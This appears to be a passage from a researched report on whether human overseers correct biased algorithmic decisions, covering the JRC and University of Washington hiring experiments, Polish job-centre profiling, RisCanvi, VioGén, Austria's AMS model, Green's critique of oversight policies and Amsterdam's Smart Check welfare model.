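| The fair system's own picks | 114.9 | 61.2 |

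Recruiters and bankers without AI did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, and those with AI did no better than those without. The generic system's picks did better than the fair system's, so anyone who cared only about money had a weak reason to prefer the discriminatory advice. Following the generic system would have earned a banker about 43 cents more and a recruiter about 84 cents more.

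Afterwards, the participants rated the generic and fair systems as equally fair, despite what the JRC had told them. Their estimates of how much they had relied on the advice were also unrelated to how often they had followed it. Inspectors should therefore probably not put much weight on a recruiter's own view of whether she trusts her CV tool too much.

### From favouring women to favouring men

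In the group without AI, the deciders tended to favour women, although 51% of all deciders had said beforehand that they preferred men. This tendency came from the recruiters, since the bankers showed no preference by sex. The preference for women disappeared with the fair system, while with the generic system, according to the 2024 paper, the deciders discriminated against women.

The reversal is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. One passage of the 2025 report says only that both systems reduced the disadvantage for men. When the results are broken down by the deciders' sex, the reversal appears among male deciders, and the effect is weaker among female deciders. The generic system's separate grade for sex also had only a marginal influence on choices. The advice clearly led people to choose men more often, but how far it moved their choices past equality is less clear.

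The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality. German deciders favoured German applicants with or without it. Italian deciders had shown no such bias when they decided alone, but the generic system led them to choose fewer Italian applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the fair system's effect on gender bias to the fact that it did not grade applicants by sex. This can't be the whole explanation, because the system didn't grade them by nationality either. Perhaps the deciders held their views on nationality more firmly, since they had rated it as more important than sex.

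Even advice with this little influence can change the outcome. Suppose deciders choose between a man and a woman 100 times, and the system gives the man the better grade 80 times. If they pick the better-graded applicant 55% of the time, men win 44 of those 80 choices and 9 of the other 20, or 53 in total. If the deciders always followed the system, men would win 80. In this example, the deciders remove most of the system's bias, but only because they ignore most of its advice, good and bad. They would have reduced the effect of a fair system's advice just as much.

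### Whether a fair system helps people discriminate

Participants who had said they preferred women chose more women, and those who had said they preferred Italians chose more Italians. This effect was about as strong with AI as without it, whichever system they used.

The JRC had tested for this because Khan (2023) argues that even unbiased advice can make discrimination worse, since better information lets a prejudiced person act on his prejudice more reliably. For example, a recruiter might hire a woman only if she is at least two points better than the best man. If the woman deserves a 7 and the man a 6, a recruiter who has to guess may overrate her and underrate him, see a gap of three points, and hire her. An accurate system shows him that the gap is only one point, so he hires the man.

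The experiment found no sign of this, which Gaudeul and colleagues consider reassuring. The result is only slightly reassuring, because a system can't sharpen people's judgement if they hardly use its advice. Khan's effect might still appear if a recruiter relied on accurate grades every day.

The JRC also concludes that overseers override fair advice partly "to fit their own discriminatory preferences". The experiment weakens this conclusion, because people who decided alone acted on their preferences just as strongly, though they had no advice to override. The simpler reading is that people already had these preferences and the fair system did not remove them.

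### Loyalty to the employer

The JRC then interviewed 13 of the deciders, all volunteers, for an hour each, and seven of them also joined group discussions. Many said they would follow their employer's policy on whom to favour, even if they could see that it was biased. One asked whose perspective the system was supposed to take, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

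Gaudeul and colleagues conclude from such remarks that overseers go along with discriminatory AI if it fits their organisation's norms and objectives. This is plausible and resembles what happened in the Dutch benefits office. But the experiment did not test it, because nobody in it was working under a boss, and 13 volunteers cannot show how common the attitude is.

The volunteers also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule a system, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They thought they were better than AI at judging applicants' personal qualities and at seeing how factors such as age and education interact. The second belief came partly from the JRC's on-screen explanation, which was meant to help people oversee the system. Its plus and minus signs gave some volunteers the wrong idea that the system added up separate grades, although a model of this kind can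 take combinations of factors into account.

### Sums, small stakes and a narrow idea of fairness

The study has several strengths. It used working professionals, nearly half of them with more than five years' experience, and paid them according to what real people had done. The JRC also registered its hypotheses in advance and published the data. However, several features of the design limit how far the results apply to an ordinary bank or HR department.

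The tasks were artificial. A recruiter's experience helps little in guessing which stranger can add quickly, and bankers don't decide on loans from only six facts about the borrower. In their real work, where more than 84 cents is at stake, professionals might do better than chance and might overrule a system for better reasons.

The models were trained on data from only 528 people, and the JRC did not test them on a separate group. The generic models were right about 92% of the time and the fair ones about 85%, but only the top 30% of applicants counted as a "yes", so a model that always predicted "no" would have been right 70% of the time. The recruiters and bankers also chose among these same 528 people. With new applicants, the models would probably have outperformed the humans by less.

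People followed the generic system as much as the fair one, even though a notice that it discriminated should have made it easier to resist. In most workplaces, people get no such notice. The finding also casts doubt on whether a warning on the login page could satisfy the AI Act's rule on automation bias.

The "fair" system was fair only in that it had no data on sex and nationality. The JRC had first tried giving some training examples more weight than others, but could not get satisfactory results for both characteristics at once, so it left them out. It kept income, however, and because women earn less than men on average, a system that rewards high income may discriminate against them indirectly. Experts at a JRC workshop made a similar objection to this definition of fairness.

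### Americans who followed biased advice

A later experiment at the University of Washington seems to contradict the JRC's. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited Americans online to screen CVs for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Most of the 528 participants who gave usable answers were not professional recruiters.

In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. The names and club memberships of two candidates suggested they were white, and those of two others suggested they were Black, Asian or Hispanic. All four were men and about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him.

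The first round came without advice. In the others, participants saw recommendations that the researchers had simulated. Some were neutral, some had a moderate racial bias that matched the preferences of three real language models or reversed them, and some recommended only one group. The participants did not know that the study was about bias. For high-status jobs, they chose as follows:

| Advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants chose more white candidates |
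|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Without AI advice, people treated the groups equally. When the advice was biased, they copied the bias almost exactly, in either direction, unless it was extreme. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) takes the drop from 100% to 90% as a sign that even if people can recognise the bias, this isn't enough to cancel it.

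A participant who rejected the unsuitable candidate had to pick three of the other four, so she was only choosing whom to leave out, and at least one person from each group got an interview. If she left out a non-white candidate in nine rounds out of ten, a white candidate had a 95% chance of an interview and a non-white one had a 55% chance. That is still severe discrimination, but the 90% does not mean that nine in ten of the candidates the system disfavoured missed out on an interview.

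The recommendations also influenced participants who said afterwards that the advice had been poor or unimportant. When severe advice for high-status jobs favoured non-white candidates, participants who thought the advice was poor were 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates.

Recruiters seem to have done better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which measured how evenly shortlists treated women and men, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, compared with 0.813 when recruiters searched by hand without the AI. The candidates whom recruiters selected from the recommendations scored 0.791, so human review closed much of the gap. The fairest shortlists came from recruiters who first looked at the recommendations and then searched by hand. Part of these differences may come from the jobs themselves if recruiters use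 the recommendations for some kinds of jobs more than others.

### Automation bias or algorithm aversion

The JRC study seems to show algorithm aversion, and the Washington study automation bias. Part of the contrast comes from what each team counted. The JRC's 55% is the share of choices in which participants picked the better-graded applicant. The Washington study's 90% is the share of rounds in which one racial group got the extra place.

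The two experiments also gave participants different kinds of choices. Wilson and colleagues made the four serious candidates as equal as they could, so participants had no good reason to prefer any of them and a recommendation was enough to decide the choice. Following it was not a mistake in any single case. The discrimination appears only when somebody adds up the rounds, and each participant saw just four. The JRC's applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, and its participants had just written down their own views on all of these, so they had plenty of reasons to disagree with the system.

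Only the JRC warned people about the bias, but this can't be the main explanation, because those with the fair system ignored its advice just as much. Discovering a bias for oneself may reduce reliance on a system more than being told about it. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) with German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on the recommendations if they noticed the bias.

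Professional experience could also matter, but in the Washington data, participants who had hired people before were about as easy to influence as those who hadn't.

The two terms also depend on what counts as a good decision. A recruiter in the JRC study who rejected the generic system's advice to hire a man lost money on average, so her decision counts as algorithm aversion. By the same decision, she resisted a discriminatory recommendation, which is what Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to encourage.

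The JRC's own summaries emphasise different findings. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), by the JRC team behind the study, said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both statements are true, but a reader of the second could easily think that recruiters did what the AI advised.

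No other team seems to have repeated either experiment. An obvious next step would be to have professional recruiters assess equally qualified candidates, and to tell only half of the recruiters about the bias.

### Remedies that nobody has tried

Gaudeul and colleagues want organisations to stop relying on individual overseers and to check people and software together. Their main proposal is to monitor the final decisions for discrimination, because testing the software alone doesn't show what people do with its advice. They also want overseers to explain their overrides and someone else to review them. Their other suggestions include guidelines on when to overrule a system, training about bias, and feedback on how earlier decisions turned out. The European Data Protection Supervisor reached a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), warning that just including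 a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

The JRC tested none of these remedies and leaves that to further research. It acknowledges that feedback will be hard to provide, because a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

The Washington study offers a little evidence on training. Some participants took an implicit association test before they read the CVs. People taking this test sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their speed is supposed to reveal unconscious associations, in this case between race and social status. The choices of those who took it first were about 13 percentage points less stereotyped. But none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, and test scores did not predict people's choices. Wilson and colleagues suggest that other ways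 of reminding people about stereotypes might work as well.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested another remedy, explanations about fairness, on people who made parole decisions with AI advice. It found that the explanations improved fairness. It measured automation bias crudely, by how often participants agreed with the AI.

Reviewing overrides looks like the weaker of the JRC's two main proposals. If recruiters behave like the JRC's deciders, they will reject the advice in nearly half of all cases and give the reviewer more explanations than they can handle. If recruiters instead accept discriminatory recommendations, as the Washington participants did, the reviewer will miss the discrimination because they see only overrides.

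Monitoring the final decisions would cover both situations, but smaller biases take longer to detect. If an employer chooses men over equally good women nine times out of ten, a dozen choices are usually enough to reveal the bias. If it chooses men 53 times out of 100, as in the example above, it needs about 2,200 choices for a four-in-five chance of distinguishing the bias from chance. A company that makes 300 such choices a year would need more than seven years.

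## Officials who can overrule a risk score

In the JRC's experiment, recruiters and bankers rejected the system's preferred applicant nearly half the time. Staff at Polish job centres changed the computer's classification of unemployed people in 0.58% of cases. Prison staff in Catalonia and police officers in Spain also rarely overrule the scores they use. An Austrian court approved a similar system because officials would have been able to overrule it.

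### Poland: a written reason for every change

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined the help they could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes the system. The computer gave points for the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from the person's file, including age, sex, disability and length of unemployment. An employee chose the other 16 during an interview, from lists of fixed answers that the unemployed person could not see. About a third of people got the third profile, which excluded them from nearly all training and subsidies.

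The employee saw the profile and could change it, but she had to type in a reason. A warning reminded her that the system registered all changes, and the ministry could inspect them. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, most staff lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble if a supervisor later questioned a change.

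Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The rules scored women differently from men. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to get the third profile. These groups may find it harder to get work, so the difference doesn't prove that the scores were inaccurate. But even an accurate score would have taken help away from the people who needed it most.

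In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool could use. The government then scrapped the system.

### RisCanvi: a score that survives its correction

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate five risks: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the terms of leave, reoffending, and violent reoffending. A short version uses ten factors and a full version uses 43. The results inform decisions on temporary leave and parole.

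Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan government, shows how the short version of RisCanvi scores the risk of violence in prison. A convicted prisoner starts with −3 points. A history of violence adds 3 points and lacking money adds 2, so a convicted prisoner with both scores 2. The cut-off for "high" is 5, so his risk is rated low. Some of the other formulas also use sex, age or whether the prisoner is Spanish.

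Psychologists, social workers and other staff enter the factors. About a hundred "validators" then decide whether the computer's risk level fits the prisoner, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. But a high score may still count against a prisoner after they lower it. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) mentions reports of several cases in which staff lowered a high score and justified the change, and prosecutors then cited the recorded original score to oppose the prisoner's release.

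The audit found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version, but it found gaps in the short one. Among prisoners who later harmed themselves, the short version had rated women as low-risk 1.34 times as often as men, so women were more likely to miss out on preventive help. Among prisoners who later reoffended, it had rated foreigners as low-risk 1.9 times as often as Spaniards. That error favours foreigners, since a low score makes release easier. A single error rate covering all wrong scores would hide which groups they help and which they harm.

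The auditors also found that the software had no documentation and that any query or change depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. In one formula, the cut-off was 0.97 in the running code but 3.20 in the paperwork. A validator who relied on the paperwork would have misunderstood what a "high" result meant.

RisCanvi is still in use. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reported that the Catalan justice department planned to introduce a recalibrated version that year. The study it covers found that 79% of the prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, so in most of these cases officials had no current score to overrule.

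### VioGén: officers who can raise the risk

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again after she reports him. An officer fills in a questionnaire and the system calculates a risk level. Officers can raise the level if they think the woman is in greater danger. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that the level determines her protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button.

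The consultancy Eticas audited VioGén without the government's cooperation. It warned that if officers have no clear instructions on when to intervene, women may get different scores depending on who handles their case. This risk is plausible, but Eticas did not measure whether scores differed in this way. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* found that only 35% of women knew their score and 80% of those interviewed reported problems with the system, but the sample was not representative.

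Better evidence is hard to get. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the Spanish government had not published comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm. An updated version, VioGén 2, has been in use since January 2025.

### Austria: a power that nobody got to use

The Austrian employment service, AMS, wanted to classify job seekers as having high, medium or low chances of finding work, and use the result to help decide what support they got. Advisers would have been able to see and correct the category. AMS planned to introduce the model nationwide in early 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020.

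*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) found that the model would put more than 30% of job seekers in the wrong category. It tended to overestimate women's chances of finding work. People with high chances were not a priority for support, so a woman whose chances were overestimated could have missed out on a training course.

The dispute over the ban lasted more than five years. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), the authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final say. But it argued that the guidelines did not bind the service and that nobody could check whether advisers followed them, so some decisions might rest on the computer's result alone. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban, but the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside in December 2023 and sent the case back.

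The Federal Administrative Court then annulled the ban for good. The main reason, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR*, was that advisers kept full authority over the decision and could use additional information to overrule the model. The court also found that advisers received comprehensive training and always interviewed the job seeker first, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. However, the employment service had already had to delete the data, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* calls the project "definitively dead".

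The system had never gone into national use, so the court could consider only what advisers would be allowed to do. Polish staff were also allowed to change their system's result, but almost never did. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, repeated the rule from the SCHUFA judgment that profiling can itself be an automated decision. If Austrian advisers had followed the model as closely as Polish staff followed theirs, the employment service might well have lost.

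### What a low override rate leaves open

The available figures for how often officials changed the result are few and mostly old:

| System | Results changed | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiles | 0.58% | 2015 | Ministry letter, cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska |
| RisCanvi | 5% or less | about 2020 | An official's estimate, reported by AlgorithmWatch |
| VioGén | 5% | 2014 | A study cited by AlgorithmWatch |
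| AMS model | no figure | – | Never in national use |

Eticas gives the same 5% for VioGén. Its audit, as quoted in the AI Incident Database, adds that the figure falls when officers feel overworked, and concludes that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight. That fall is a reason for concern, but the 5% alone doesn't support the audit's conclusion.

An official who changes 6 of 1,000 results has an override rate of 0.6%. The rate is the same whether the computer got 6 results wrong and she corrected them all, or it got 300 wrong and she corrected only 6, leaving 294 people with the wrong result.

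Officials who never override a score may still shape the result. In Poland, the list of obstacles to finding work had 22 options, but none for homelessness. One employee told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if employers were turning a man away because he had no address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person got the third profile, whatever the automatic score. An employee who picks the answers to produce a particular profile doesn't need to change it afterwards, so the log will record that she accepted the computer's result.

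Almost half of the employees (49.3%) had overruled the Polish system at least once by changing a profile.

### Catching 30 errors and adding 95

A high override rate isn't a sign of good oversight either. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The official rejects 60% of the wrong ones, which is quite impressive, and only 10% of the right ones:

| | Recommendations | She rejects | Errors afterwards |
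|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Right | 950 | 95 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 | 115 |

Suppose an official reviews 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. She rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 95 of the right ones, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 115. She is six times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, but there are 19 times as many right ones. To avoid adding errors overall, she would have to reject no more than 30 of the 950 right recommendations, about 3%.

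The same official would help a lot if the system were less accurate. If 300 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, she would correct 180 of them and wrongly overrule 70 correct ones, leaving 190 errors. At these rates, she reduces errors whenever the system is wrong more than about one time in seven. So the more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a person to improve on it by overruling it.

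Some errors are worse than others, however. If the official is a Spanish police officer, the 30 corrections might protect women whom the police would otherwise have left in danger, and the 95 new errors might give women more protection than they need. Many people would prefer that result, even with more than twice as many errors, as long as the police have enough officers to provide the protection.

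An authority that wants to know whether its officials help would have to take a random sample of all recommendations, including those the officials accepted. People who have seen neither the score nor the official's decision would then judge each case. The authority could then count the errors before and after the official's review, separate harmful errors from harmless ones, and compare women with men and foreigners with citizens. If 80 of the 95 new errors affected women, the official would be discriminating against women even if the scores were unbiased.

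Later outcomes are a less reliable way to find out whether the official or the score was right. If a prisoner with a high score does not harm himself, the score may have been wrong, or staff may have prevented the harm. The Catalan prisons also did not systematically record outcomes for each assessment, so Dribia Data Research recommended that they start. It further recommended that the system automatically generate a report on accuracy and bias at least every six months.

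### Green's case against relying on overseers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise officials' discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that they all depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's errors and biases and adapt its results to the individual case, and that most of the evidence suggests people can't.

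Police officers in London believed that a live face recognition system was right three times as often as it was. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favour release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The usual remedies are limited, since explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green also sees a problem in governments adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff and then asking the same staff to check its predictions.

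If overseers cannot do this job, Green argues, requiring them is worse than useless, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. His main example is a 2016 judgment of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which had doubts about a risk score but let judges consider it in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green finds this contradictory, because a score is only useful if it changes some sentences, and then it needs to be good enough for that purpose.

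The requirement also shifts blame to the official who uses the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective was responsible for a poor investigation, but the chief and the suppliers had put such a system into use.

Green therefore wants the institution to carry the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision. It would also have to show in experiments, first with lay people and then with staff like its own, that people can oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green would ban some uses outright, such as face recognition by the police, because even perfect oversight would only make an unjust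 practice run more smoothly.

The Austrian ruling fits Green's argument. The advisers' power to overrule the model made it lawful, although Achterhold and colleagues had already found that the model would misclassify more than 30% of job seekers. *El Estado algorítmico*, whose examples include VioGén and RisCanvi, similarly concludes that the AI Act's oversight duty is ineffective in practice. It proposes a "reserve of humanity" in public decisions, whereas Green doubts that more human judgement would help unless someone has tested it.

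### The call screeners of Allegheny County

The best-known evidence against Green's pessimism comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Staff there answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect, and decide which families to investigate. A tool predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years.

For a time, the software miscalculated some information about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, so staff saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score it displayed was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Staff could look up the correct information in the county's data systems and take it into account, according to the summary in *The State of AI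 Ethics Report (October 2020)*.

This is stronger evidence than an override rate because the researchers knew which scores were wrong. It also comes from real work rather than an experiment. Green acknowledges that the staff caught many errors, but cites other research in which an algorithm's mistakes made experts' judgements worse.

The two findings are compatible. The Allegheny staff had a second source of information that contradicted the score, and they had the authority to act on it. Polish staff had 20 seconds per question and little to compare the profile with. Needing approval did not stop staff in Allegheny, but having to write a reason seems to have discouraged staff in Poland, so it probably matters a good deal whether staff expect their supervisors to support them.

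Discrimination is harder to catch than a miscalculation. If neighbours and teachers report poor families more readily than rich ones for the same behaviour, the file and the score will both reflect this bias, and an official who compares the two won't see it.

Green would leave the decision to people alone where the evidence is unclear. A second reply to him is that people make mistakes too. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, writes that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If Catalonia dropped it until somebody proved that oversight works, more prisoners might stay in prison with no gain in accuracy. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* also cites research suggesting that risk assessments are most accurate when professionals follow a structured procedure and can still overrule the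 model.

Agencies may also find it hard to provide the proof Green asks for. Participants in the JRC's study largely ignored the advice they got, while those in the University of Washington's study copied it, so an agency could get the result it wants by its choice of experiment. Green would also require agencies to keep monitoring staff after a system is in use, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race. This monitoring could expose a misleading experiment.

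The AI Act requires a small part of what he proposes. A public authority must describe its oversight measures in the fundamental-rights assessment before it first uses a high-risk system. It does not have to show that the measures work, and no elected body has to approve them.

In Poland, outside institutions eventually challenged the scoring system in ways that individual employees could not. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to obtain the interview questions and scoring rules, the audit office criticised the system's effects, and the human rights commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court. Job centres had used the system for about five years when the government scrapped it. Green's proposal would have required the ministry to publish its case for the system before the first interview.

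## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

Amsterdam did much of what Green asks of governments. Before relying on a model called Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) to select welfare applicants for investigation, the city tested it for bias, compared it with its own caseworkers and listed it in a public register. The model passed the bias test the second time, but it performed badly on real applicants in 2023, and the city abandoned it.

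The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the magazine MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces MIT Technology Review's article. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model, ran their tests on its confidential data and sent them the totals.

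### Fifteen facts about an applicant

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. People who receive too much have to pay it back, and according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city mainly wanted to keep them out of debt. The city projected that its AI model would spare up to 125 people debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

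Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first review of an application. It calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The designers chose a type of model that lets staff see what raised a score. They left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin.

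The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with foreigners, the model would learn that bias.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, describes three human checks after the model flagged an application. One employee decided whether the application warranted an investigation, a second investigated, and a third, from another department, made the final decision. Staff also received training and instructions to guard against automation bias. These checks could protect an applicant from a wrong refusal, but only the first employee could spare the applicant an investigation.

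### The council of welfare recipients

The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its personal data commission approved the project. In late 2021, city staff also presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and their advocates. But in March 2022 the council told them to stop.

The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, summarises several objections from the council. The council considered it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of fraud, and thought the city's algorithms lacked democratic control. It also thought analysing every applicant's data was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

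The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. That dealt with the first objection but not the last, which would apply even to a perfectly unbiased model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because its members were too afraid of another scandal like the one over childcare benefits. The elected city council heard of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start using it.

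### Opposite biases in the model and the caseworkers

In May 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

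The city checked its caseworkers in the same way, which governments rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias to the model's, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model had no information about nationality, yet it treated foreigners worse than the caseworkers did.

Both results depend on investigators' judgments about which flags were wrong. If investigators were stricter with foreigners, they would have confirmed some flags they would have dismissed for Dutch applicants, and the true bias against foreigners would be larger than measured.

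### Four ways to measure the same model

Whether the model was biased also depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those whose applications needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
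| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first row compares selection rates, as in the CV example. The model looks biased against foreigners on the first three measures and against Dutch people on the last.

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly, and it thought the accuracy of the flags had more to do with efficiency. This is a reasonable choice for welfare, but it made the disparity look smaller. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who needed no investigation, they were 70% more likely to be flagged, and people who filled in their forms correctly will probably care more about this figure. The two figures differ because only 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in this test needed no investigation, compared with 53% of the Dutch, so the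 wrong flags fell on a smaller group.

Two measures are especially common in research on fairness. Equal rates of wrongful flagging means that people with nothing wrong in their applications run the same risk of a flag, whichever group they belong to. Equal accuracy of flags means that a flag is equally likely to be right for each group. An invented example shows how they conflict:

| | Group A | Group B |
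|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with a serious error | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 60 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Correct applications flagged | 90 of 900 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Flags that are right | 60 of 150 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

In both groups, people with correct applications have a 10% risk of being wrongly flagged, but a flag is right only 40% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B. Suppose the city raises group A's figure to 60% while still finding 60 errors there. The model can then wrongly flag only 40 of the group's 900 correct applications, or 4.4%. People with correct applications in group B would then have more than twice the risk of those in group A.

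A model can satisfy both measures if it misses a larger share of the errors in one group. If it flagged only 53 of group B's 200 errors, along with the same 80 correct applications, its flags would be right 40% of the time in both groups. But it would then find 60% of the errors in group A and 27% in group B. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. When the groups' error rates differ and some flags are right and others wrong, a model cannot equalize wrongful flagging, the accuracy of its flags and the detection of errors all at once.

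### Reweighting the past

The city tried to correct only the bias by nationality, by giving some training examples more weight than others. Suppose that the training data contain 100 files on Western and 100 on non-Western nationals, and that investigators marked 40 and 60 of them as suspicious. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 files and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have the equivalent of 50 suspicious files. The weights are reversed for the unsuspicious files. This weakens the link in the data between suspicion and facts that tend to go with a foreign nationality.

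On the test data, the model now wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. However, the gap between the two groups in the accuracy of flags grew. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap grew too. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

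Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting the totals for one group would not protect smaller groups within it. In this example, each group has 100 people:

| Wrongly flagged | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 | 20 | 30 of 200 |
| Men | 20 | 10 | 30 of 200 |
| Both | 30 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 60 of 400 |

The model wrongly flags non-Dutch women twice as often as Dutch women, even though tests by sex alone and by nationality alone find no bias. An auditor can find this difference by splitting the data further, until the groups become too small to measure.

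### The pilot

In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, much as the caseworkers had done.

A gap of 22% could be due to chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, for example, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. This may be why Openresearch.amsterdam describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. However, the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, later told the city council that the algorithm had contained "enormous bias". According to De Koning, the city could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate.

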